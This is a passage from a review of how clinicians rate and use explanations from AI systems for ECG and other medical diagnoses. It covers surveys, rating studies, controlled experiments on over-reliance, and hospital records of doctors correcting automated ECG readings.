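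A much larger survey suggests that explanations matter to doctors. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* reports answers from 756 professionals, more than half of them cardiologists. Among the cardiologists, 64% had high confidence in AI for treatment, and 84% did if it came with explanations. The survey covered AI in cardiology generally, not ECG software, and only 7.8% of respondents had formal training in AI. Its result does not contradict the UK interviews, because a doctor may welcome explanations when the software's accuracy is unknown but see no need for them once it is established.

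### Ratings of heat maps

Interviews about future software leave participants to imagine the explanation. In rating studies, clinicians look at particular explanations and score them.

Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, showed three clinicians 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The clinicians first judged from the ECG alone how likely it was that a coronary artery was blocked. They then saw a heat map from a deep network and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3.

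| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of the heat map | 0.96 |
| Helpfulness in identifying or ruling out a blocked artery | 0.66 |
| Confidence in the network's predictions | 1.71 |

The clinicians thus had more confidence in the network than in its heat maps. That confidence may have come largely from seeing the network agree with their own readings, since the clinicians and the network were about equally accurate (AUROC 0.855 and 0.872, respectively). Riek and colleagues asked about confidence only when the maps were shown, so the ratings do not show whether the maps raised or lowered the clinicians' confidence in the network.

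The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues suspect that this happened because the network's filters span all 12 leads at once. The maps could still be faithful, because the network may have used subtle changes in those two leads, such as a dip opposite a rise elsewhere, or signals that they share with the other limb leads. The ratings show only that the maps did not match what the clinicians would have pointed to.

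*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes how two physicians reviewed Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions by a network trained to predict a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG. Neither physician could find an ECG feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas. They expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but most did not. After the review, they had less confidence in the network.

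Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians had no accepted sign to look for. Hicks and colleagues had earlier found that maps consistently highlighted the downslope of the R wave, but they used median beats, so their maps could not vary from beat to beat. Neither physician's listed experience included cardiology, although knowing the usual ECG signs might not have helped with this task.

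The physicians noticed that the maps for women were more often mostly dark blue (93%, compared with 60% for men), meaning that Grad-CAM found little of importance. They suggested that the network had learned to recognise men and classified everyone else as female. This is a useful hypothesis for a developer to test, but it came from comparing many maps, which a doctor with one patient cannot do.

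The physicians also asked for the predicted probabilities and for the distribution of sexes and diagnoses in the data. This information could help a doctor decide when to rely on a network, even though it doesn't explain how the network works.

Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, asked five clinicians to choose between a heat map and a counterfactual. All five preferred the heat map, because it clearly showed which part of the ECG mattered. In the interviews cited in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, clinicians similarly favoured importance scores that they could take in at a glance.

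Beck and John showed clinicians one illustration of each kind of explanation. The heat map was a single coloured trace, while the counterfactual display had three traces to compare: the patient's ECG, a normal version of it and an average example of the arrhythmia. The clinicians may have preferred the heat map because it was simpler. Their preference is also not evidence that heat maps accurately reflect how the model works, and Arends and colleagues advise caution with heat maps because they may not.

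### Ratings of counterfactuals and written reports

In *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025), medical experts gave fairly good ratings to counterfactuals for a range of ECGs. The method replaces parts of some leads with the same parts of another person's ECG until the network's output changes. The experts rated how much more apparent each result made the signs of the patient's abnormality, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69, with the highest rating for right bundle branch block (4.04) and the lowest for sinus bradycardia, a slow but otherwise normal rhythm (3.11).

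Only four ECGs received mostly unfavourable ratings, because of flaws in their counterfactuals. One counterfactual contained flat or distorted stretches copied from a poor recording. Another removed a left bundle branch block but introduced an atrioventricular block. In two cases of sinus bradycardia, the supposedly normal version still had a heart rate of about 50 beats per minute.

If the method worked as designed, the network classified those two altered ECGs as normal despite the slow rate. The experts called the explanations misleading because the explanations left the abnormality uncorrected, but they may have faithfully shown a fault in the network or its training labels. A developer who kept only highly rated explanations would have discarded this evidence.

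The most favourable ratings come from a survey of 12 cardiologists in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system for wearable heart monitors that classifies single beats. The system feeds 40 measured features, such as QRS duration, into a large set of decision trees rather than a deep network, and gives each feature a Shapley score. A language model then turns the three to five most important features into a short written report.

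| Statement | Cardiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The report increases trust | 11 of 12 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| I would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the statement about trust runs from 61.5% to 99.8%. At least two cardiologists said the report increased trust but did not agree that they would be comfortable using the system. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation.

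The reports use terms that cardiologists already know. One report attributes an abnormal result to a QRS duration of 162 ms and an inverted T wave, both of which a doctor can check on the trace. It also describes these signs as strongly suggesting a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the ventricles. But the classifier's output for that beat was only "anomaly", and the language model apparently added the diagnosis. The diagnosis is a sensible reading of the signs, but a cardiologist who found it convincing would be wrongly crediting it to the classifier.

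### Ratings of interpretable models

Few studies have asked clinicians to rate interpretable ECG models, and the formal ratings are mostly of prototypes.

A cardiologist and an internist scored ProtoECGNet's prototypes, which are stored ECGs, from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's average was 4.29 for how well a prototype represented its diagnosis and 4.48 for clarity. The internist's averages were 3.59 and 4.73. The study excluded ECGs that the physicians identified as mislabelled, which probably raised the scores. The physicians saw no patient's ECG or prediction beside the prototypes, so they judged whether the prototypes were good examples, not whether they explained a diagnosis.

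There is even less evidence from clinicians for an older prototype model. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) describes a network with 23 heartbeat prototypes and states that two independent cardiologists verified what it had learned, but this statement can't be compared with scores for other models.

Song and colleagues showed seven final-year medical students prototypes next to patients' ECGs. The students judged 20 cases covering four diagnoses, without knowing which of two prototype models each explanation came from. One model had learned its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs, and the other directly from diagnosis labels.

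| What the students accepted as good | Prototypes learned without labels | Prototypes learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype as an example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| The match between the prototype and the patient's ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The model trained on labels was more accurate on this collection of ECGs, but the students rated it lower. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that help the network classify ECGs but that people find less typical of the diagnosis. The students could not have noticed the difference in accuracy, because the study used only cases that both models had classified correctly.

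Clinicians in the UK interviews liked the coloured ECGs produced by a rule-based method. But in none of these studies did clinicians compare an interpretable model with a deep network and its heat map on the same ECGs, so the ratings do not yet show whether clinicians would prefer Rudin's approach over post-hoc explanation.

### Why the ratings differ

The rating studies differ in several ways at once, including who designed the explanation and whether the raters saw mistakes.

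| Study | Raters | Explanation | Mistakes among the cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Heat maps for a network from the same research group | Yes, some wrong predictions | Slightly helpful |
| Storås and colleagues | 2 physicians | Existing method, Grad-CAM | No wrong predictions | Not useful; confidence fell |
| Beck and John | 5 clinicians | Illustrations of two formats | Does not apply | Heat map preferred |
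| Li and colleagues | Medical experts | The team's own counterfactuals | Yes, some faulty counterfactuals | Fairly helpful |
| Khalid and colleagues | 12 cardiologists | The team's own written reports | None described | Increased trust |
| Song and colleagues | 7 medical students | The team's own prototypes | No wrong predictions | Mostly convincing |

The three teams that rated their own new method all got favourable results. This could happen without bad faith, because developers choose the examples and write the questions, and participants may want to be polite. Khalid and colleagues asked whether people agreed that the report "increases trust", which is more likely to get a yes than a neutral question. Song and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding which model produced each explanation, although both models were prototype networks.

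The choice of cases matters at least as much. Khalid and colleagues used representative normal and abnormal beats, and both published examples are clear-cut. A wide QRS complex is a convincing reason to call a beat abnormal because cardiologists already accept it as one. The physicians in Storås and colleagues' study had to make sense of a task that no doctor can do. This difference in tasks might by itself explain why the two groups' opinions differed.

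A good explanation should help a doctor notice when the network is wrong, but a bad one may make the error more persuasive. Correct predictions can't test this, because a plausible explanation merely confirms them. Riek and colleagues included ECGs that the network got wrong, which makes the modest ratings they report more informative than high ratings for correct cases alone. But they average the ratings over all 100 ECGs, so a reader cannot tell whether clinicians rated the maps differently when the network was wrong.

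The form of the explanation may also have made a difference. A doctor can read what the software measured in a written report, such as a QRS duration of 162 ms, whereas a heat map shows only where to look. To separate this effect from the others, researchers would have to show the same clinicians both forms for the same predictions, including wrong ones.

### Why a rating of trust cannot show that trust is warranted

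Suppose two programs produce equally well-written reports, but one is right in 95 of 100 cases and the other in 75. If researchers show cardiologists ten correct reports from each, the cardiologists will probably rate the programs similarly. Eleven of 12 might say that each program's reports increase their trust. That extra trust could lead them to accept more of the less accurate program's 25 errors.

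Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues suggest changing a model's quality to see whether trust changes too, but none of the rating studies did this. Song and colleagues came closest by comparing two models of different accuracy, and their raters preferred the explanations from the less accurate one.

A fall in confidence is just as hard to interpret. The network in the study by Storås and colleagues was wrong on 26% of the test ECGs, so the physicians may have been right to trust it less. But they saw maps only for correct predictions, so their doubts came from how the maps looked, not from any mistake they had seen.

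More trust helps only doctors who trust a model too little. The UK clinicians who ignored every printed reading might benefit from trusting the software more, if it deserved that trust, but a junior doctor who already accepts whatever the machine prints would be worse off. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that explanations can make advice more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

Rating studies could come closer to measuring warranted trust if they included both correct and wrong outputs and asked doctors how much they would rely on each one. A useful explanation would lower the ratings for wrong outputs. But doctors may not act as they say they would, so researchers also need to measure their decisions with and without explanations.

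## What clinicians do with explanations in controlled experiments

Controlled experiments that compare clinicians' decisions with and without explanations are most informative when they report results separately for cases when the model is right and when it is wrong, because an overall average can hide over-reliance. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes all its advice more persuasive can raise average accuracy even though clinicians catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

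Two experiments tested cardiologists on ECGs. Larger experiments on prescriptions, chest X-rays and skin lesions show more clearly what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Written explanations beside an ECG

In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) asked 44 doctors in Siena, 25 residents and 19 specialists, to diagnose 20 ECGs. The doctors received diagnostic advice with explanations that they believed an AI system had generated, but the team had simulated the system and a cardiologist had written the explanations. For example, when the advice was "atrial fibrillation", the explanation mentioned absent P waves and irregular QRS complexes.

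The advice was right for 70% of the ECGs, slightly better than similar readers had managed in an earlier study. The explanation was wrong or did not quite fit for 40% of them. Explanations were sound for all five easy ECGs but faulty for four of the nine moderately difficult ones and four of the six hardest. Faulty explanations were most common where readers were least able to spot them. The team gave the first five cases correct advice and explanations so that early mistakes would not make readers distrustful.

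About half of the doctors first diagnosed each ECG without advice, then could revise their diagnosis after seeing the advice and again after seeing the explanation. The rest saw the advice with the ECG, then the explanation. The team counted how many diagnoses changed after the explanation appeared.

The doctors also rated their trust in AI for reading ECGs before and after the experiment. Trust rose significantly among the less experienced doctors but not among the experts, although both groups started at similar levels. Some of the extra trust may have been warranted, since the advice was more accurate than the average reader. But it did not come from an ability to judge the explanations, because the doctors rated faulty explanations almost as highly as sound ones. The difference was 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every sound explanation outscored every faulty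 one. Even so, the doctors' ratings of the explanations correlated more strongly with their final trust (0.71) than with their initial trust (0.27).

Higher ratings also correlated with more changes of diagnosis (0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong. The latter was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 20 ECGs could easily miss a real effect. Cabitza and colleagues call the danger that an otherwise good explanation misleads its reader the "white-box paradox".

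Doctors changed their diagnoses most often when both the advice and the explanation were correct. Whether the advice was correct had a clear effect, but whether the explanation was correct had little effect by itself. This is possibly because the explanation prompted doctors to look at the ECG again, and they found support there for correct advice. However, a second look might have had the same effect without any explanation. No group was given only a second look, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

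The Siena results cannot show whether written explanations work better than heat maps, because the same team had studied heat maps on ECGs in a separate experiment in 2021. Cabitza and colleagues cite a companion study, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, as evidence that the accuracy of the final diagnosis can depend on whether the doctor or the AI goes first. In the Siena experiment, this order made no significant difference to the doctors' final trust.

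### Learning a model's criteria

Doctors have little basis for judging a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues (2023) tried to give them one in *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* by teaching cardiologists what a model had learned.

They trained a random forest on 178 ECG parameters to find patients with an ejection fraction below 40%. They then grouped the flagged ECGs that had similar SHAP scores. The groups combined six findings:

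- inverted T waves in leads I, V5 and V6
- low voltage in leads I, II and V4 to V6
- Q waves in leads V3 to V6
- slow activation of the ventricles in leads I, V5 and V6
- a long S wave (the downward part of the QRS complex after the R wave) in leads V2 and V3
- a long corrected QT interval

The same six findings emerged from ECGs at a second hospital. Seven cardiologists read 100 ECGs, half of them from patients with weak hearts, then watched a video about the findings and read the same ECGs again in a different order.

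| Measure | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| Weak hearts found (sensitivity) | 37.4% | 71.1% |
| Other patients correctly cleared (specificity) | 88.3% | 76.6% |

The cardiologists almost doubled the number of ECGs they flagged, from about 25 to 47. They were selective, flagging many more of the ECGs from patients with weak hearts and only somewhat more of the others. But the gain in accuracy depends on the mix of patients. In the hospital's own test data, only about 10% of ECGs came from patients with weak hearts. With that mix, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would lower overall accuracy from about 83% to 76%, because the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra cases found. A hospital might still accept more false alarms to find more cases if the next step is only an echocardiogram.

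The experiment had no group that reread the ECGs without watching the video, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The result suggests that doctors can learn new signs from a post-hoc explanation, but because the cardiologists worked without the model's advice, it does not show whether they would recognise the model's mistakes. Katsushika and colleagues note that they have not applied the method to a deep network.

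### What happens when the advice is wrong

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both the benefits and harms of explanations in 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases and had to choose the right drug from five. Students first divided 100 points among the drugs by how likely they thought each was to be correct, then divided the points again after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The team randomly assigned students to see the recommendation with or without the model's reasoning.

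GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of advice that is right, the overall effect is

change in accuracy = p × 6.3 − (1 − p) × 4.9

At 73.4% this gives a gain of 3.3 points. The gain disappears if the model is right less than about 44% of the time, and even a good model can fall below that on the results that matter most. In the earlier example, only about one in nine of the alarms Attia's network raised for a weakly pumping heart was correct. If explanations had the same effect there, they would lower the accuracy of clinicians' judgements about those alarms by almost 4 points. The students' task was different, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a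 model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its explanations will help.

According to Khanna and colleagues, the harm arises because language models justify wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and people tend to take good reasoning as a sign of a correct answer. In one of their examples, "ST elevation indicates poor blood supply to the heart" sounds just as authoritative when the patient has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can also cause ST elevation.

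The students' certainty grew by 4.6 points with an explanation even when the advice was wrong. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the model's two best choices with a percentage for each. When the advice was wrong, students who saw percentages lost more points with an explanation (6.6) than those who saw a single recommendation (3.1). Khanna and colleagues think that a percentage leaves the reader in doubt and that the explanation then settles the doubt in favour of the model.

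Competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most, 12.4 points when the advice was wrong, and gained only 3.6. They had more correct answers that bad advice could change. Newer language models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but Khanna and colleagues expect the explanations of those mistakes to be more persuasive. Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Cabitza and colleagues, similarly found that when a model recommended the wrong treatment, explanations could make clinicians less accurate than a black box did.

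Practising physicians may be harder to mislead. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a skin lesion study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Lay people and primary care physicians looked at photographs with an AI diagnosis alone, with a diagnosis and an explanation written by a language model, or with images of similar conditions.

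Wrong advice lowered the lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the diagnosis and by 21.1% when they also saw an explanation. Correct advice with an explanation raised it by 13.4%, more than the other formats did. The physicians resisted explanations that did not fit their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With explanations, however, their confidence was a better indicator of whether they were right. This could matter in practice because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test.

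The physicians probably did better than the lay participants because they could check an explanation against the photograph. By the same reasoning, a cardiologist should be safer with an explanation of first-degree AV block, which can be checked against the ECG, than with one of a weakly pumping heart.

### Text and heat maps compared

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared several forms of explanation in the same 85 doctors and medical students, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a language component of the AI model generated the written explanations.

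Three radiologists rated how factually accurate each explanation was, not how faithful or plausible it was. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung even if the AI's diagnosis is wrong and the shadow had no influence on that diagnosis. Accurate explanations helped only when the AI's advice was correct.

| | Mostly accurate explanation | Mostly inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
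| **Right advice** | Helps the clinician accept it | May lead the clinician to reject it |
| **Wrong advice** | May lead the clinician to accept it | Helps the clinician notice the mistake |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (no explanation, text, heat maps, or both). When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than with heat maps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the advice was wrong but the text was fairly accurate, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no explanation.

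When the explanation and the advice matched in quality, text and a heat map together worked best, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than without an explanation. A heat map over an irrelevant part of the lung can expose a mistake that fluent text would obscure. But nobody at the bedside knows in advance whether the explanation and the advice match, and when they did not, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

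Participants liked the text explanations best. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each X-ray without an explanation, about 40 with a heat map and 43 with text or both.

These results are relevant to recent ECG systems that pair a classifier with a language model, because the systems' written reports could persuade a doctor who does not check the measurements. Kayser and colleagues tested text that a model wrote from radiology reports, without measurements, so their findings may not extend to reports in which the doctor can check every statement.

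### Small gains from heat maps and named features

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies. In the most direct test of a heat map among them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% changed for the worse.

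The review counts this study among the 23, out of 34, in which explainable AI improved decisions. It compares the surgeons' unaided accuracy with their accuracy when they had both the prediction and the heat map, but almost all of the improvement came from the prediction. A count of "positive" studies can therefore greatly overstate the value of explanations if some of the improvements attributed to explanations came from predictions.

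In other heat-map experiments in the review, the maps either did not improve accuracy or reduced it. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured maps than with the predictions alone. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the software's explanations became more detailed.

Explanations in medical terms did better in a study of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with an added explanation that named a feature dermatologists use and showed where the network had found it. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

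The gain is just under half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. An earlier version of the system, which showed every feature the network detected, including doubtful ones, had not improved accuracy significantly. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the long lists may have confused people. The newer version shows only the feature detected with the highest confidence.

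Every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the improvement may come from having seen the images before. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies in radiology have found that doctors remember images poorly. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis in both rounds would have shown whether seeing the images twice contributed to the improvement.

The dermatologists may also have gained simply by agreeing with the AI more often. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with it 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them. The network's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on its test images, so agreeing with its answers more often would usually help, whether or not the dermatologists understood them. Chanda and colleagues do not report the dermatologists' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell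 whether the explanations helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

The system resembles a concept bottleneck, but its network gives the diagnosis and the features as separate outputs. The diagnosis does not have to follow from the named features, so the experiment tested explanations in familiar terms rather than a model whose reasoning dermatologists could follow.

### Over-reliance and failing systems

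Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which only 11 considered whether explanations make clinicians accept wrong predictions, and six tested this directly. Two of the six found explanations helped, two found they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on images that the researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them.

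The review also describes a larger experiment that it left out of its main analysis because people rather than software had designed the explanations. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical information. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look at explanations more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe, which may be one reason the heat maps did not help.

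The two studies with good results both made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and the readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small, but they suggest a way to use prototypes on ECGs. Software could find the examples closest to the patient's trace, one with the suggested diagnosis and one without it, and show them side by side so the doctor can decide which is the better match.

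As another safeguard, Hatherley and colleagues suggested making doctors record their own reading before they see the model's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They recruited 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians, who each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with AI advice. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the team lowered its actual accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

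Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Those who first gave an independent answer did about as well without help at the end as at the beginning, so participants' hearing and judgement had not deteriorated. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the advice was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite.

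Giving an answer before seeing the advice did not help. In the last ten recordings, participants who answered first scored 52% after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had got worse, but when asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

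The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment measures how well clinicians notice failure without them. Schlicker and colleagues propose that explanations or warnings of uncertainty could help clinicians notice. The results of Khanna and colleagues make this doubtful for explanations in fluent text, since their students became more certain of wrong answers. The proposal is more plausible for explanations that are visibly wrong when the model is wrong, as some of the heat maps in the chest X-ray study were. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and manufacturers can detect failures better than a busy physician can, because they can monitor results across many patients.

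A comparable case in ECG reading would be a network that begins to fail after a hospital buys new machines. A doctor who reads a few dozen ECGs a day and gets correct advice on most of them would have fewer clues that the network was failing than Schlicker's participants, who heard ten wrong answers in a row.

### Experiments with transparent models

Rudin expects people to correct a readable model when they have information that it lacks. In *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how lay users work with such a model. Users who could see its workings were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large errors. Cabitza and colleagues summarise the results as showing that these users were no better at following the model when that would have helped, and that they failed to correct even its most striking errors.

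The invented formula for weakly pumping hearts shows how this could happen. If the software reports a QRS duration of 200 ms when the true duration is 100 ms, the formula gives a patient outside intensive care a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.05. A doctor who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and may feel reassured, but only looking at the trace will reveal the wrong duration. Following a model's reasoning takes attention, which may leave the reader with less for the patient's data.

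How lay users behave is weak evidence of how cardiologists would, because cardiologists know what a QRS complex of 200 ms looks like and might notice one at once. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that people who understand a model will automatically correct it. It also shows that predicting a model's output, which Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding, is a different skill from recognising when the output is wrong.

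One study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed gave six clinicians prototypes and scores for named concepts. The clinicians became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and their confidence rose in both cases. Khanna and colleagues found the same pattern with written explanations. Six people are too few to establish that prototypes do no better than text, but the result doesn't support the idea that building interpretable parts into a model prevents over-reliance.

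### A trial of interpretable and explained ECG models

None of these experiments compared an interpretable ECG model with a deep network and its explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found that direct comparisons between kinds of explanation are rare even in medical imaging, where researchers have done far more work with clinicians. Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed a reader study that would compare a network with and without an explanation. A trial that also tested Rudin's position would need five conditions.

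| What the clinician sees with the ECG | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Unaided accuracy |
| The network's result | Effect of the network's advice |
| The network's result and a heat map | Effect of the heat map |
| The interpretable model's result | Effect of the interpretable model's advice |
| The interpretable model's result, its formula and its measurements marked on the trace | Effect of being able to read the model |

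The practical question is whether clinicians do better with the full interpretable model or with the network and its heat map. Researchers can use the other conditions to explain the difference. If clinicians do worse with the interpretable model, for example, these conditions show whether its advice was less accurate or whether clinicians gained nothing from reading the formula.

Each clinician should work in every condition, in random order and with different ECGs each time, so that differences in skill cancel out. The team would report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, along with their confidence, time, and how often they switched to a right or a wrong diagnosis. The study would also need at least two tasks. One is detecting first-degree AV block, where a readable model should have its greatest advantage because the clinician can measure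 the PR interval. The other is detecting a weakly pumping heart, which would show whether readability still helps when the clinician can check the measurements but has no independent way to judge the conclusion.

The trial would be more informative if some clinicians saw a sham explanation, such as a heat map from a network with random weights, which reflects nothing the real network learned. If they did as well as clinicians who saw the real map, the real map's faithfulness to the network could not be why it helped. Cabitza and colleagues call for research of this kind on "placebic" information, which looks like a reason but carries no meaning.

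Such a trial would have to be large, because over-reliance is measured on wrong results, which are the minority. Suppose clinicians accept 50% of wrong results with a heat map and 45% with a readable model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial with separate groups would need about 1,560 decisions on wrong results per group. A clinician who reads 20 ECGs, with wrong advice on 30% of them, makes six such decisions, so each group would need about 260 clinicians. Fewer would be needed if the same clinicians worked in every condition, but Siena's 44 doctors and 20 ECGs would still be far too few.

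Raising the share of wrong results would make the trial cheaper but less realistic. Clinicians who see a mistake in one of every three ECGs may become more suspicious than they would be of a model that is wrong once in fifty. A trial could present mistakes at both rates and test whether clinicians miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

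## Evidence from hospital use and clinical trials

Hospitals have used rule-based ECG programs for decades, so their records show how doctors respond to a computer's reading in routine care. Deep networks are newer to hospitals, but researchers have tested several in randomized trials that compare patients whose doctors received the network's result with patients whose doctors did not.

### How often doctors change a rule-based reading

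*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated and final reports of 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the automated reports, which were written by GE's 12SL program. This share fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023 as the hospital adopted newer versions of the program, although it reached 47.6% in 2015–16.

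Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change, and nobody established the right diagnosis independently, so the 31.3% is not an error rate. They also report that physicians deleted "anterior infarct", a statement about damage to the front wall of the heart, from 44.6% of the changed reports that contained it. The rate among all reports that contained it must be lower.

Physicians with less than 15 years' experience accepted the program's readings most often, changing 24.7% of them. Those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The rate rose and then fell with experience, although Chiu and colleagues suggest that experience brings closer scrutiny. Eight physicians supplied more than half of the ECGs, so the habits of a few people could have produced the pattern. Without the correct diagnoses, no one can tell how much of the junior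 physicians' acceptance was over-reliance.

A smaller Polish study did have an independent standard. For *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025), Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues recorded ECGs from 526 adults with heart complaints on a Spacelabs Healthcare machine. Trained medical students read each ECG, and two cardiologists who had not seen the machine's reading checked their work. The machine was wrong on 208 ECGs, about 39%. Of the 193 faulty readings that the researchers sorted by type, 112 missed an abnormality and 111 reported one that did not exist, so some contained both mistakes. Errors were more common in people aged 60 or over (46%) than in younger people (32%).

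The 39% includes minor mistakes, such as a wrong value for the heart's electrical axis, as well as dangerous ones. In one serious published example, the machine reported atrial fibrillation in a 78-year-old man who had first-degree AV block. In another, it reported normal sinus rhythm with first-degree AV block in a 70-year-old woman who had atrial fibrillation. The written criteria for both diagnoses are short and clear, but a program can apply them correctly only if it has found the P waves.

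### Uncorrected readings of atrial fibrillation

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) examined the consequences of such mistakes in an older Swedish study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. They collected every ECG that the Glasgow program had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter at 31 primary care centres in the first half of 2016, keeping one per patient. Experts reread all 988 ECGs and found that 89 of the labels were wrong. The program was wrong in 7% of its atrial fibrillation reports and 34% of its flutter reports. In about half of the wrong cases, extra beats had made a normal rhythm irregular.

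Records contained the primary care doctor's own reading in 77 of the 89 cases. Doctors had corrected the program in 41 of these and accepted its mistake in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, for a condition they did not have. None had a major bleed, and five later received the right diagnosis.

Hospital doctors seem to correct false computer reports more often than primary care doctors do. Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies in which physicians corrected 76% and 85% of them, compared with 53% in Swedish primary care. In nine of the Swedish cases, the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the program every time. The Swedish study started from positive reports, so it could not count cases of atrial fibrillation that the program had missed.

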